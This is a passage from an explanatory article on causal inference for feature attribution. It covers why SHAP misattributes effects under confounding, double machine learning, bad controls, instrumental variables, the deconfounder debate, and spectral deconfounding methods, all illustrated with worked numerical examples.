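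| Feature | Direction according to SHAP | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | negative | small, positive |
| Advertising spend | positive | none |
| Bugs reported | positive | none |
| Sales calls | positive, but too small | positive |
| State of the economy | positive | positive |

The published code shows why discounts look harmful. Each unit of product need, which has a standard deviation of about 1, directly adds 1.26 to the log-odds of renewal (the logarithm of the chance of renewing divided by the chance of not renewing). A 50% discount, larger than any customer gets, would add only 0.175. A customer whose need is one unit below average loses 1.26 and gets a discount about 6 percentage points larger, which adds back roughly 0.02. Product need is not one of the model's inputs, so the model uses a large discount as a sign that a customer is about to leave.

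Bug reports are misleading for a similar reason. Running into a bug makes renewal slightly less likely, and reporting it has no effect on renewal, but a customer who bothers to report bugs usually needs the product.

Advertising spend differs in that both of its causes, usage and the last upgrade, are in the table. The training method is biased towards simple models, and one column that summarises two real causes lets the model predict well with fewer splits. Dillon and colleagues consider this the more dangerous mistake. No company would add bugs to increase renewals, but one could easily believe that advertising increases them and find out otherwise only after spending the money.

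SHAP estimates the economy's effect correctly because the economy varies independently of the other features and of the hidden variables. Such features are rare outside experiments.

### Double machine learning

To estimate the effect of advertising separately from its causes, Dillon and colleagues used double machine learning, a method that Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues set out in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016). Let D be the feature in question, Y the outcome and X the columns to adjust for. The method has three steps:

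1. Train a model to predict D from X, and subtract its predictions from D.
2. Train another model to predict Y from X, and subtract its predictions from Y.
3. Regress what is left of Y on what is left of D. The slope is the estimated effect.

To see why this works, suppose that

Y = θD + g(X) + ε

where θ is the effect, g can be any function and ε averages zero whatever D and X are. Averaging both sides over cases with the same X gives E[Y | X] = θ · E[D | X] + g(X). If we subtract this from the first equation, g disappears:

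Y − E[Y | X] = θ · (D − E[D | X]) + ε

The part of advertising spend that usage and upgrades can't predict is unrelated to them. If it is still correlated with the part of renewal that they can't predict, advertising must affect renewal, provided there are no other common causes.

In a linear regression with few columns, the three steps give exactly the same answer as regressing Y on D and X together. They differ when the models are flexible or use regularisation, which pulls predictions away from the truth. The earlier table of smoking and staining shows the difference. Staining has no effect on lung damage there, but ridge regression on both columns gives it some weight. Let λ be the size of the ridge penalty (it was 1 in the earlier example), and apply the same penalty in steps 1 and 2 but not in step 3:

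| Penalty λ | Effect of staining, one ridge regression | Effect of staining, double machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.1 | 0.076 | 0.008 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |

At λ = 0.1, the first two steps remove 91% of smoking's influence from staining and 91% from lung damage. The false effect comes from multiplying the two remaining 9% shares, so it is less than 1%. The error of the single regression shrinks roughly in proportion to the penalty, whereas the error of double machine learning shrinks in proportion to the square of the penalty. Small errors in the two predictions hardly change the final estimate, a property statisticians call Neyman orthogonality. This property doesn't help when the predictions are poor, and at λ = 1 double machine learning is no better than the single regression.

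The method also uses cross-fitting, in which the software divides the rows into groups and makes the predictions for each group with models trained on the other groups. Otherwise a flexible model could fit some of the noise in its training rows, and its errors would then be correlated with the data used in step 3.

Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, give a common benchmark for how accurate the predictions have to be, which is that the errors of both models shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of rows. With 10,000 rows, n^(−1/4) is 0.1, and the product of two errors of that size is 0.01, about the size of ordinary sampling error. No known method reaches this rate for a completely general function of many columns, and the available proofs often don't cover models run with their default settings.

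The choice of model can therefore change the conclusion. Ahrens and colleagues re-examined a study of how much faster jobs are filled when they pay more on MTurk, a website where people do small online jobs. The analysis had to adjust for the jobs' written descriptions, and different reasonable models for the first two steps gave substantially different answers. Ahrens and colleagues recommend comparing several models, and stress that the method helps only once the analyst has justified the choice of columns.

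### Advertising and discounts

To estimate the effect of advertising, Dillon and colleagues adjusted for the seven other features. Adjusting for just usage and the last upgrade would have been enough, because they are the only causes of advertising spend in the graph. The paper correctly found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85).

The p-value alone would be weak grounds for telling a real company that its advertising is useless, and the width of the confidence interval matters more here. In the simulation, a customer who uses the product on half of all days and has had no recent upgrade always gets advertising worth between 0.45 and 0.495 units. If the first step predicts this spending accurately, very little variation remains for the third step, and the resulting estimate can be compatible with a large effect as well as with none.

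The same procedure failed for discounts. After adjusting for the other seven features, it estimated a large negative effect, although the true effect is small and positive. None of these features measures product need precisely, so the parts of discount and renewal that they can't predict both still contain information about product need. Double machine learning attributes the resulting correlation to the discount. To get the right answer, the company would have to measure product need, randomize discounts in an experiment, or find an instrument that already introduces some randomness into who gets a discount.

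### Columns to leave out

Adjusting for every available column, as in these two runs, can remove part of the effect being estimated. Each sales call in the simulation adds 0.035 to the log-odds of renewal directly, 0.105 by leading to another interaction, and about 0.126 by increasing product need. Adjusting for interactions removes the 0.105 from the estimate, and adjusting for usage and discounts, which partly reflect product need, removes some of the 0.126. When Dillon and colleagues trained a model on sales calls alone, its explanation came much closer to the true effect.

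Adjusting for a consequence of the feature is harmless only if that consequence doesn't affect the outcome. According to *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022), when there are no hidden common causes, a valid adjustment set must block all non-causal paths and must not contain any variable through which the feature affects the outcome, or any consequence of such a variable. For example, if smokers buy ashtrays, adjusting for ashtrays neither distorts nor improves the estimated effect of smoking.

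With hidden variables, adjusting for a consequence can even reverse the sign of an effect. Suppose that smoking S and air pollution P both leave tar T in the lungs, that tar and pollution damage them, and that the table doesn't record pollution:

T = S + P + e₁

Y = T + P + e₂

Let S, P and the noise terms be independent with variance 1. Each unit of smoking adds 1 to lung damage, and a regression on smoking alone finds this. When tar is added to the regression, the best prediction becomes 1.5T − 0.5S, so smoking appears to protect the lungs. This happens because, among people with equal amounts of tar, the heavier smokers have probably breathed cleaner air. Tar is a collider between smoking and pollution, and adjusting for it causes the same kind of distortion as the collider bias in Shapley values.

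Leaving out everything that comes after the feature doesn't always prevent this, because some colliders don't come after the feature. In the dye works example, adjusting for stained fingers gives hours at the works a false effect of −0.2, although the hours don't cause the stains. Hidden dye work affects both the hours and the stains, and hidden smoking affects both the stains and the lungs. Epidemiologists call this structure an M-graph, after its shape when drawn.

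A column can be both a common cause and a collider. Zhao and Hastie give a graph in which a column affects both the feature and the outcome. Two other variables affect that column, and one of them also affects the feature while the other also affects the outcome. Leaving the column out keeps a back-door path open, but adjusting for it alone opens another. The analyst has to adjust for the column and one of the other two variables.

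In data that follow the same people over time, a common cause of the feature and the outcome may change in response to the feature. *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"* (2026) finds that a standard regression is then biased whether it includes or omits the common cause.

### How much harm bad controls do

Statisticians call a column a bad control if adjusting for it makes an estimate worse. Dillon and colleagues advise adjusting when in doubt, because an unnecessary adjustment tends to hide or split a real effect, whereas a missing one tends to create a false effect. Hünermund, Louw and Caspi (2023), in *Double machine learning and automated confounder selection*, tested what happens when an analyst supplies many columns and lets an algorithm choose among them.

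They used a version of double machine learning based on the lasso. It selects the columns that help to predict the outcome and those that help to predict the feature, then runs an ordinary regression with all the selected columns. Each simulated table had 1,000 rows and 100 candidate columns, some of which were connected to the feature and the outcome. The true effect was 1, and the table shows the average error over 10,000 runs:

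| What the connected columns are | 1 of 100 connected | 10 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common causes | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Colliders, as in the M-graph | 0.054 | 0.120 | 0.134 |
| Consequences that affect the outcome | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| The same, sharing a hidden cause with the outcome | 0.134 | 0.534 | 0.728 |

The last two rows show the error in the direct effect. That is the only reason the third row looks harmless. Its estimate still omits every effect the feature has through its consequences.

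One bad control among 100 columns caused an error of 5% or 13%. The selection step doesn't prevent this, because it picks columns that are strongly correlated with the feature, as bad controls often are. In the M-graph simulation with ten colliders, it typically selected all ten. A simpler lasso that chose columns using only the outcome typically selected five, and its error was about the same.

Hünermund and colleagues also re-analysed US survey data on the pay gap between men and women. The economists Blau and Kahn had adjusted for 50 characteristics, including education and occupation, but left out marital status because they thought it was probably tied to women's decisions about work. Hünermund and colleagues suggest that unrecorded circumstances affect both whether women marry and what they earn. When they let the algorithm use marital status, it selected that column in all six survey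 years. The estimated gaps were on average 10.6% larger than in an ordinary regression without marital status. For 2011, for instance, the estimate was 15% instead of 13.5%.

This example is less convincing than the simulations because nobody knows the right answer. The increases are also about the size of the standard errors, and in 1981 marital status hardly changed the estimate from double machine learning. Still, the data show that the choice of one column can matter as much as sampling error.

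Bad controls can create false effects as well as hide real ones, so the advice to adjust when in doubt is too simple. The largest errors in the simulations came from adjusting for consequences of the feature, which an analyst can often identify from the order of events. Colliders that precede the feature are harder to recognise, but the bias from adjusting for them passes through two hidden variables and is often weaker. In the smoking examples, failing to adjust for smoking gives staining a false effect of 0.5, while wrongly adjusting for staining gives dye-works hours a false effect of −0.2.

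A reasonable approach is to exclude any column that the feature could have changed, then adjust for earlier columns that plausibly affect both the feature and the outcome. Hünermund and colleagues rightly warn that timing alone isn't enough to justify adjusting for a column. They would require a separate justification for each one, which in practice means adjusting for fewer columns.

Flaxman and colleagues trained a network, FADO, that estimates the effect of every feature in a new table in one pass, so the analyst doesn't have to choose an adjustment set. They trained it on simulated tables from causal models whose effects they could calculate. On new tables from the linear simulations without hidden causes, FADO's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true effects, compared with 0.62 for estimates based on each feature's correlation with the outcome. With hidden common causes, the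 correlations were 0.74 and 0.60, and FADO's average error for features with no effect rose from 0.02 to 0.17 standard deviations of the outcome.

These tables came from the same kinds of simulation as the training data, which gives the network an advantage. When several causal models fit a table equally well, the best the network can do is average their effects, weighted by how common each model was in training. For the table of staining, lighters and lung damage, its estimate would therefore depend on how often the training simulations included a hidden cause like smoking.

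### Measuring each column's share of the confounding

Once an analyst has chosen an adjustment set, it may be useful to know which of its columns matter most, for instance to decide what a future study has to measure. *ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley values for this. The feature of interest is a yes-or-no treatment, and the players in the Shapley game are the columns to adjust for.

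For a set S of columns, let d(S) be the average difference in outcome between treated and untreated cases that are alike in S. The method takes the estimate with all the columns, d(all), as the true effect. The confounding that remains after adjusting for S is

b(S) = d(S) − d(all)

and the value function is v(S) = −b(S). A column's Shapley value is the average amount of bias that it removes when added to the adjustment set. The values add up to b(∅), the difference between the unadjusted comparison and the fully adjusted one.

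In the earlier drug example, patients who took the drug recovered about 5 percentage points less often than the others, but adjusting for sex showed a gain of 5 points. The bias was therefore about −10 points. Sex was the only column, so its Shapley value is also −10 points.

This differs from asking which columns predict the treatment or the outcome. Brockschmidt and colleagues describe a column U and two noisy copies of it. Only the first copy affects who is likely to get treated, and only the second affects the outcome. U adds nothing to a model of the treatment or a model of the outcome, so its SHAP value can be zero in both. But adjusting for U removes all the confounding, as does adjusting for either copy, so each of the three columns gets one third of the total. These equal shares do not mean that the analyst has to adjust for all three.

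Shapley values can also reveal biases that cancel. In another of their examples, a treatment has no effect and the biases from two common causes offset each other exactly, so the unadjusted comparison is correct. Adjusting for the first cause alone produces a false effect of 0.10, and adjusting for the second alone produces one of 0.33. The Shapley values are +0.12 and −0.12. This is another reason to be careful with partial adjustment, since an analyst who measures only one of these causes would do better not to adjust for it.

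Computing b(S) requires a new model for every set of columns. To avoid training thousands of them, Brockschmidt and colleagues use TabPFN, a network already trained on simulated tables, which takes the rows of a new table as input and predicts outcomes without further training. They first use it to estimate the fully adjusted effect. Then, for each set S, they use the columns in S to predict every case's outcome with and without treatment, and average the differences. When there are many columns, they evaluate only a sample of the sets. The method is still slow. An exact calculation for 11 columns and 5,000 rows took seven and a half hours on powerful graphics processors, and an approximation based on 128 sets took 27 minutes.

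In simulations with 4 to 17 columns, the true common causes got the largest values, and columns that affected only the treatment or only the outcome got values close to zero. With 200 columns, the results were less reliable. A more informative test used data from a randomised HIV trial with 1,054 patients. Because treatment was assigned at random, no column could be a common cause, and all the values were close to zero. When the researchers replaced the treatment and outcome with simulated ones that depended on five of the columns, those five got the largest values.

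They also applied the method to 5,735 critically ill patients, some of whom had a catheter inserted into the heart. A score for the severity of illness was among the most important columns, which is plausible because sicker patients are more likely to get a catheter and to die. Patient identity numbers were given almost no importance. The right answer for this dataset isn't known, so these results are only a check on plausibility.

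Small samples can produce misleading values. *Confounding SHAP*, from the documentation of the Shapley value package shapiq, works through a simulated table with 200 rows and four columns. The difference is 1.29 before adjustment and 0.49 after, so a bias of 0.80 is divided among the columns. The only common cause gets 1.11, and the other three columns get 0.11, −0.21 and −0.21. If these rows follow the equations in Brockschmidt and colleagues' paper, the true average effect is about 1. The adjusted estimate would then be only about half the true effect, and much of the 0.80 would be estimation error rather than confounding.

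The main limitation is that the method treats the fully adjusted estimate as the truth. If the table lacks a common cause, such as product need in the renewal data, the values measure the distance to a wrong estimate. Brockschmidt and colleagues acknowledge this. Bad controls cause a similar problem, which their simulations don't test. Suppose the treatment is employment at a dye works and the only other column is finger staining. ConfoundingSHAP would use the false effect created by adjusting for staining as its reference and identify staining as the source of confounding, although the analyst should not have adjusted for staining at all.

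## Correcting for common causes that were not measured

The simulated software company couldn't estimate the effect of its discounts because its table had no column for product need. An analyst can't adjust for a hidden common cause directly, but can make up for the missing column in two ways. One uses an instrument, which is a variable that changes the feature and has no other connection to the outcome. The other requires many features that share the hidden cause and uses the correlations among them.

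### Instruments

Suppose again that the hospital doesn't record smoking, U, and that stained fingers lead doctors to treat patients earlier:

X = U + W + e₁

Y = U − 0.2X + e₂

X is staining, Y is lung damage and W is dye work, which the hospital does record. All the terms on the right except X are independent and have variance 1. Staining then has variance 3 and a covariance of 0.4 with lung damage, so regressing damage on staining gives a slope of about +0.13 instead of −0.2.

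Dye work has nothing to do with smoking. People who do one more unit of it have, on average, one more unit of staining and 0.2 less lung damage. Since they smoke no more or less than others, the staining must account for the difference, and its effect is the ratio

Cov(W, Y) / Cov(W, X) = −0.2 / 1 = −0.2

This is the right answer, in a case that FCI couldn't resolve.

Sun, Xia and Liu (2024), in *Data-Faithful Feature Attribution*, list three conditions for a valid instrument. It must be correlated with the feature (relevance), it must be uncorrelated with the hidden common cause (exogeneity), and it must affect the outcome only through the feature (the exclusion restriction). An analyst can check relevance in the table. Checking the other two generally requires outside knowledge, because exogeneity involves a variable that nobody recorded and the exclusion restriction rules out any other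 route to the outcome.

The ratio shows what happens when those two conditions fail. If fumes from each unit of dye work add c to lung damage, and dye work has a covariance of r with smoking, the estimate becomes

−0.2 + (c + r) / Cov(W, X)

With c = 0.2 and r = 0, staining appears to have no effect. The estimator divides the error by the covariance between the instrument and the feature, so a weak instrument magnifies the error from even a small violation.

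An instrument needs different treatment from a common cause. Adding dye work to the regression moves the weight of staining from +0.13 to +0.30, further from the truth. Holding dye work fixed removes variation in staining that is unrelated to smoking, so smoking accounts for a larger share of what remains.

### Two-stage estimation

Two-stage estimation gives the same answer as the ratio and extends to more complicated models:

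1. Train a model to predict the feature from the instrument. In the example, predicted staining equals W.
2. Regress the outcome on the predicted feature. The slope is −0.2.

The predicted staining varies only because of dye work, so it contains none of the variation due to smoking. If there are other columns to adjust for, the analyst includes them in both stages.

When the effect isn't linear, replacing the feature with its predicted average is no longer enough, because the average of a curve differs from the curve at the average. Sun and colleagues therefore predict a whole distribution. Let X be the feature that the hidden cause affects, C the other columns, W the instrument, and

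Y = g(X, C) + ε

where ε contains the hidden cause. If the instrument is valid and the hidden cause doesn't affect the other columns, then

E[Y | C, W] = E[g(X, C) | C, W] + E[ε]

A first model learns how X is distributed for each value of C and W. A second model, f, learns to match the recorded outcomes when its output is averaged over that distribution. If training succeeds, f equals g plus the constant E[ε]. Sun and colleagues then compute ordinary feature attributions for f. The constant cancels out of every attribution, so the attributions describe g, the part of the outcome that the features produce.

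For models that can't be trained this way, they draw random values of the feature from the first model and fit an ordinary model to those. This isn't equivalent to the original training, because the random values contain noise unrelated to the outcome, which pulls the estimated effect towards zero. In the staining example, a linear model fitted to such values would give −0.07 instead of −0.2.

### Ability, education, hours and income

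The main example in the same paper is a model that predicts weekly income from education and working hours, but not from ability. Ability is uniform between 0 and 1. Education is ability plus an independent uniform term, hours are also uniform between 0 and 1, and

income = education × hours + ability

Consider a person with an education of 1.5, where the average is 1, and hours of 1, where the average is 0.5. People with this much education have an average ability of 0.75, compared with 0.5 in the population. An ordinary model learns this and adds the extra 0.25 to its prediction. A model without the confounding adds the population average of 0.5 for everyone. Their average outputs are:

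| Known features | Ordinary model | Model without confounding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Education | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| Hours | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Both | 2.25 | 2.00 |

In the ordinary model, education contributes 0.50 if it comes first and 0.75 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.625. In the model without the confounding, it contributes 0.25 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.375. The Shapley value of hours is 0.625 in both models. The values add up to 1.25 and 1.00, as they should. Education and hours are independent, so marginal and conditional averaging give the same results.

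(The paper prints 0.875 and 0.625 for education and 0.325 for hours, which don't add up to these totals. Its table gives 0.5 instead of 1.0 for the average of education times hours when hours are 1, and the value for hours contains a further slip. The difference of 0.25 for education is correct.)

In the ordinary model, education's credit includes the 0.25 that comes from ability. The two-stage model is meant to correct this, but its credits would not correctly explain a model that a bank or employer actually uses.

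### Mother's education as an instrument

Sun and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data that included a valid instrument. Its errors in the credit given to the confounded feature were much smaller than those of ordinary SHAP. They were also smaller than those of integrated gradients, an attribution method that adds up a model's slopes along a straight line from a baseline case to the case being explained. With boosted trees, which require the shortcut with random values, ordinary SHAP did better than the new method when the hidden cause was weak.

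The test on real data used a survey of 758 people in the US labour market, with the logarithm of weekly earnings as the outcome. Sun and colleagues hid the participants' IQ scores and their scores on a test of knowledge about the world of work, so ability became a hidden common cause of education and earnings. They used the mother's years of education as the instrument. The benchmark was the credit that education received in a model that included the scores.

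Ordinary SHAP's estimate of the credit for one year of education was off by 57%, and the instrument-based version's was off by 18%. The paper describes this as an improvement of up to 67%, but its table implies error reductions of 67% to 75% across one to five years of education and both attribution methods.

This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the instrument probably violates both of the conditions that require outside knowledge. Educated mothers may pass on money, contacts and advice that raise their children's income without any extra schooling. The instrument is also related to ability, which the survey measured. The mother's education has a correlation of 0.23 with IQ and 0.20 with the work test, compared with 0.34 with the child's own schooling. Sun and colleagues concede that the instrument is "not perfectly ideal", but consider it valid enough because it correlates less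 with IQ than with schooling.

Suppose that IQ is the only hidden cause, that there are no other columns, and that one standard deviation of IQ raises log earnings by γ. The instrumental-variable estimate of the effect of one standard deviation of schooling is then too high by γ × 0.226/0.340, or 0.66γ. The estimate from an ordinary regression is too high by γ times the correlation between IQ and schooling. The instrument therefore gives a smaller error only if that correlation is above 0.66, which would be high for a test score and years of schooling.

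The reported improvement may have another explanation. The benchmark gave education less credit than ordinary SHAP did, so any method that moderately reduced the credit would have come closer to it. The comparison also averages the absolute size of the credits, so a credit with the wrong sign would not count as an error. The benchmark adjusts for two test scores, which probably don't capture everything that affects both schooling and pay.

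Sun and colleagues also tried a more famous instrument, the quarter of the year someone was born in. American children born early in the year start school at an older age, so they have completed less schooling when they can legally leave at 16. Birth dates are unlikely to depend on ability, which makes this instrument more plausible than the mother's education. But it is very weak. Among people born in the 1920s, average schooling was 11.39 years for those born in the first quarter and 11.57 for the fourth. If people born in the fourth quarter earned just 1% more for some other reason, the estimated effect of a year of schooling would be too high by 0.01/0.18, or almost 6 percentage points. The instrument also changes schooling mainly for people who leave as soon as they can, so it provides little information about the effect of a university degree, for example.

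In this census data, the credit for an extra year of education averaged 2.18% of log weekly wages with ordinary SHAP and 2.06% with the instrument. The lower figure with the instrument is consistent with the idea that ignoring ability exaggerates the value of education, but the difference is small and the census has no measure of ability to check it against.

An instrument also corrects only the features it shifts. Smoking affects lighters as well as staining, so the hospital would need a second instrument for lighters, such as a shop that gave them away at random. Ulmer, Scheidegger and Bühlmann (2025) note in *Spectrally Deconfounded Random Forests* that an analyst needs at least as many instruments as there are features with an effect, which is rarely realistic in a table with hundreds of columns.

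### The deconfounder

Having many columns can also help. If smoking affects 50 features, the correlations among them contain a lot of information about how much each patient smokes. *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (Wang and Blei, 2018) proposes a method based on this idea, called the deconfounder.

Their example is a film producer who wants to know how much each actor adds to a film's revenue. Genre is a common cause, since action films hire different actors from comedies and also tend to earn more. If the table doesn't record genre, some actors will get credit for it. But actors who work in the same genre often appear together, so the cast lists indirectly reveal the genre. The method has four steps:

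1. Fit a factor model to the features, leaving out the outcome. A factor model gives each case one or more hidden values, z, and assumes that the features are independent among cases with the same z.
2. Check the model by hiding some entries of the table and testing whether it predicts them well.
3. Estimate z for each case. This estimate is the substitute for the hidden common cause.
4. Estimate the effects of the features on the outcome while adjusting for the substitute.

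Wang and Blei argue that a hidden cause of several features makes them correlated, so if the features are independent once z is held fixed, it seems that no other hidden cause affects more than one of them. The method can't detect a hidden variable that affects only one feature and the outcome, because such a variable doesn't make features correlated with each other. Wang and Blei therefore assume that there is none. They acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption, but consider it weaker than the usual one that there are no hidden common causes. For example, a director's reputation will usually affect several features, because a famous director attracts many good actors.

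Geneticists had long used similar methods to adjust for shared ancestry, which affects many genes at once. In a simulation with 5,000 people and 100,000 locations in the genome, the deconfounder lowered the typical error in the estimated effects on height from 0.496 to 0.412. Most of the error remained, though some of it would have occurred even without confounding, because there were 20 times as many locations as people.

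### Why the substitute may not be enough

The smoking example shows a problem with the last step. When the table contains staining, x₁, and lighters, x₂, the best estimate of smoking from these two columns is

ẑ = (x₁ + x₂)/3

Because the substitute ẑ is a combination of the features, a regression of lung damage on x₁, x₂ and ẑ has no unique solution. The correct weights are 0, 0 and 1, but the false weights from the original model, 1/3, 1/3 and 0, fit exactly as well. A penalty for large weights would select one solution, but that choice would not be based on any further evidence about the lungs.

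Wang and Blei also describe their method as a way to construct instruments, because the part of a feature that the substitute doesn't explain should be unrelated to the hidden cause. With a finite number of columns, that part is still somewhat related to the hidden cause. If we use x₁ − ẑ as an instrument for staining, its covariance is 1/3 with lung damage and 1 with staining, so the estimated effect is again 1/3.

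D'Amour (2019), in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, proves that the problem is general. Suppose we know exactly how smoking affects staining and lighters, but not what affects the lungs. Each row of this table describes a world that would produce the same data on the three recorded columns:

| Effect of one unit of smoking on lung damage | Effect of one unit of staining, and of one more lighter |
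|---|---|
| 2 | −0.33 |
| 1 (the true value) | 0 |
| 0 | 0.33 |
| −2 | 1.00 |

The proxies could be protective, harmless or very harmful. In D'Amour's linear example, the data also fit effects with the opposite sign from the true ones and effects almost twice as large.

Here too, adding columns helps only with questions about single features. In the smoking example with 99 proxies that all have equal effects, each proxy's effect could be anywhere from −0.09 to 0.11 given the data, but their combined effect could be anywhere from −9 to 11. D'Amour gives a series of problems in which the number of features grows without limit while the uncertainty stays just as large relative to the true effects.

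In *Comment*, D'Amour (2019) explains this as a conflict between two uses of the same columns, as measurements of the hidden cause and as the features whose effects we want to know. If the columns measure the hidden cause imperfectly, it still varies among cases with the same features, and the table doesn't show how that variation affects the outcome. If they measure it perfectly, cases with the same features all have the same value of the hidden cause. There are then no light smokers with a heavy smoker's fingers and belongings, so we can't observe the effect of the belongings alone.

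Analysts can get around this by assuming a particular form for the relationship, for example that the hidden cause's effect jumps between groups while the features' effects are smooth. D'Amour warns that such an assumption has to be true of the world, not merely consistent with the data. Imai and Jiang reach a similar conclusion in *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2019). They welcome the method as the start of a new line of research but think the restrictions it needs may severely limit its use.

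### The dispute with Ogburn and colleagues

Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen made a harsher criticism in *Comment on "Blessings of Multiple Causes"* (2019). They argued that it is wrong to claim that a good factor model captures every hidden cause of several features. Wang and Blei (2019) answered, in a reply with the same main title as their original paper, that the original paper contained "no foundational errors". They stressed that their theorems apply when the features determine the substitute exactly, as happens in the limit of infinitely many features. They also noted that the method increases the variance of the estimates, and they don't recommend it when the features affect one another.

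*Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2020) then gave a small numerical example, illustrated here with an invented story. Half of a studio's scripts are promising. The studio casts exactly one of two stars in each promising script and either both or neither in each weak one, choosing at random in each case. Each star then appears in half of all films, whether or not the other does, and neither star's presence alone is informative about the script. There is no correlation for a factor model to explain, so the model passes its check with a substitute unrelated to the scripts. But the two columns together are enough to tell exactly which scripts are promising. Films with exactly one star have the promising scripts, so they would do better than the rest even if the stars had no effect on revenue.

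According to Ogburn and colleagues, the original argument made two mistakes. The first was to infer that because the features are independent of each other, they are also independent of the film's other prospects. The second was to infer that because each feature individually is unrelated to those prospects, the features are jointly unrelated to them.

Wang and Blei responded by adding two assumptions in *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder* (2020). Ogburn and colleagues agree that a factor model recovers the hidden cause under these assumptions, but they add that this creates a new problem for the original theorems. If the features determine the substitute exactly, a formula that combines one set of features with a different value of the substitute is meaningless, like asking for the average outcome when A = 1 and A² = 10.

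The critics are right that a good factor model isn't enough to identify the effects of all the features. But an analyst who wants the effect of only one feature, or a few, can treat the others purely as measurements of the hidden cause. Wang and Blei develop this approach in *Multiple Causes* (2019), and D'Amour also finds it more promising. If the other features reveal the hidden cause almost perfectly, it is enough to adjust for them in the ordinary way, which is why the false weight of a proxy falls as the number of proxies grows. D'Amour suggests using the factor model to judge whether this condition holds, though the independence tests are difficult. He also still has to assume that no hidden variable affects both the outcome and just one feature.

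### Shrinking what the columns share

Ćevid, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2018), in *Spectral Deconfounding via Perturbed Sparse Linear Models*, aim to separate true effects from the false ones that hidden causes create, without estimating the hidden causes. They assume that only a few features affect the outcome, while each hidden cause affects many features. The fitted weights are then the sum of a few large true effects and many small false ones.

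Their method uses the singular values of the table, which measure how much the rows vary along different combinations of columns. A hidden cause that moves many columns together creates a combination with a very large singular value. The Trim transform reduces every singular value d above the median to the median:

new d = min(d, median)

The analyst applies the same transformation to the outcomes and then fits a lasso. In a table with more rows than columns, the transformation would not change the result of a regression without a penalty. The transformation works by changing which weights the penalty removes first.

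Suppose the table has 99 columns, each equal to smoking plus its own noise of variance 1, and very many rows. Smoking is hidden and raises lung damage by 1 per unit. One of the columns is staining, which lowers damage by 0.2, and the other 98 have no effect. Let the lasso minimise half the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute weights:

| Penalty λ | Staining, original data | Each other column, original data | Staining, transformed data | Each other column, transformed data |
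|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.19 | 0.010 | −0.19 | 0.010 |
| 0.02 | −0.15 | 0.009 | −0.17 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.007 | −0.09 | 0 |

In the original data, the penalty removes the one real effect and keeps the 98 false ones, because the columns all move together and the lasso can predict the influence of smoking with very small weights on many of them. After the transformation, the columns' shared variation is no larger than the rest of their variation. The small false weights now reduce the error by less than they add to the penalty, so the lasso drops them before the real one.

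Ćevid and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the error shrinks at the same rate as the lasso's error would if there were no hidden causes. A common alternative, especially in genetics, is to remove the first few principal components entirely. The analyst must decide how many to remove, which is hard when the number of hidden causes is unknown. The Trim transform avoids this decision and keeps part of any real effect that lies along those components.

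The method fails if the hidden cause affects only a few columns. If smoking affected staining and none of the other 98 columns, the false part of the staining weight would be 0.5 before and after the transformation, and nothing would distinguish it from a real effect of that size. A large singular value shows that some variable affects many columns, but another hidden variable could still affect only one of them and the outcome.

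The assumption that few features have real effects is just as important, and the data can't confirm it either. If each of the 99 columns really did a little harm, the lasso would delete real effects. D'Amour found the same ambiguity in the deconfounder. Ćevid and colleagues resolve it by assuming that many small effects in the same direction come from a hidden cause.

### Deconfounded forests

Ulmer and colleagues extend the idea to random forests, so the features can have effects of any shape, but the hidden causes must still affect the features and the outcome linearly. An ordinary regression tree splits the rows into groups and predicts the average outcome in each group. The deconfounded tree chooses its splits and predictions to minimise the squared error after the Trim transform. Because the transform mixes information from different rows, the groups' predictions depend on one another,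 and the algorithm has to re-estimate them together after each split.

One simulation had 1,000 rows, 500 features and 20 hidden causes, each of which affected all the features. Only four features affected the outcome. The researchers measured a feature's importance by how much the splits on it reduced the error. In the deconfounded forest, those four features ranked highest. In an ordinary forest, the highest-ranked of the four was 134th and the lowest-ranked was almost last.

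The difference is large, but the ranking comes from a single simulated dataset that satisfied the method's assumptions. Even on that dataset, one of the four real causes was barely more important than the features with no effect, and the forest's partial dependence plot for it was almost flat. A high rank therefore didn't mean the forest had learned the shape of the effect.

Ulmer and colleagues then repeated the comparison 200 times in each of several settings, measuring how close each forest came to the true effects. The deconfounded forest did clearly better once there were more than 20 features, and its error stopped falling at about 50. More hidden causes made both methods worse. When the hidden causes affected only some of the 500 features, the deconfounded forest did roughly as well as it would without confounding once they affected about 200. It still did better than the ordinary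 forest when they affected fewer.

They also used data on gene activity in 11,485 cells, with 382 genes as features and the activity of another gene as the outcome. The two kinds of forest made very similar predictions on the original data. The researchers then added an artificial hidden cause that affected all the genes. As they made this cause stronger, the ordinary forest's predictions changed more and more, while the deconfounded forest's stayed fairly stable. This shows that the method can resist the kind of confounding it was designed for, but not that either forest had found the real effects in the original data. The forests' initial agreement could mean that there was little confounding, or that the hidden causes affected too few genes for the method to help.

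When the simulations had no hidden causes, the deconfounded forest did almost as well as the ordinary one. Ulmer and colleagues conclude that an analyst who is unsure whether there are hidden causes risks little by using it and could benefit a lot. But in those simulations, the features were independent of each other apart from the effects of the hidden causes. In many real tables, one recorded column affects many others, which violates the method's assumptions.

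Suppose the hospital does record smoking, along with 98 proxies, and that only smoking affects the lungs. With a penalty of 0.02, a lasso on the original data gives smoking a weight of 0.98 and every proxy a weight of zero, which is almost exactly right. After the Trim transform, the same penalty gives all 99 columns a weight of zero, including smoking, the only real cause. This happens because smoking is what the columns have in common, so the transform removes about 98% of the smoking column's variance.

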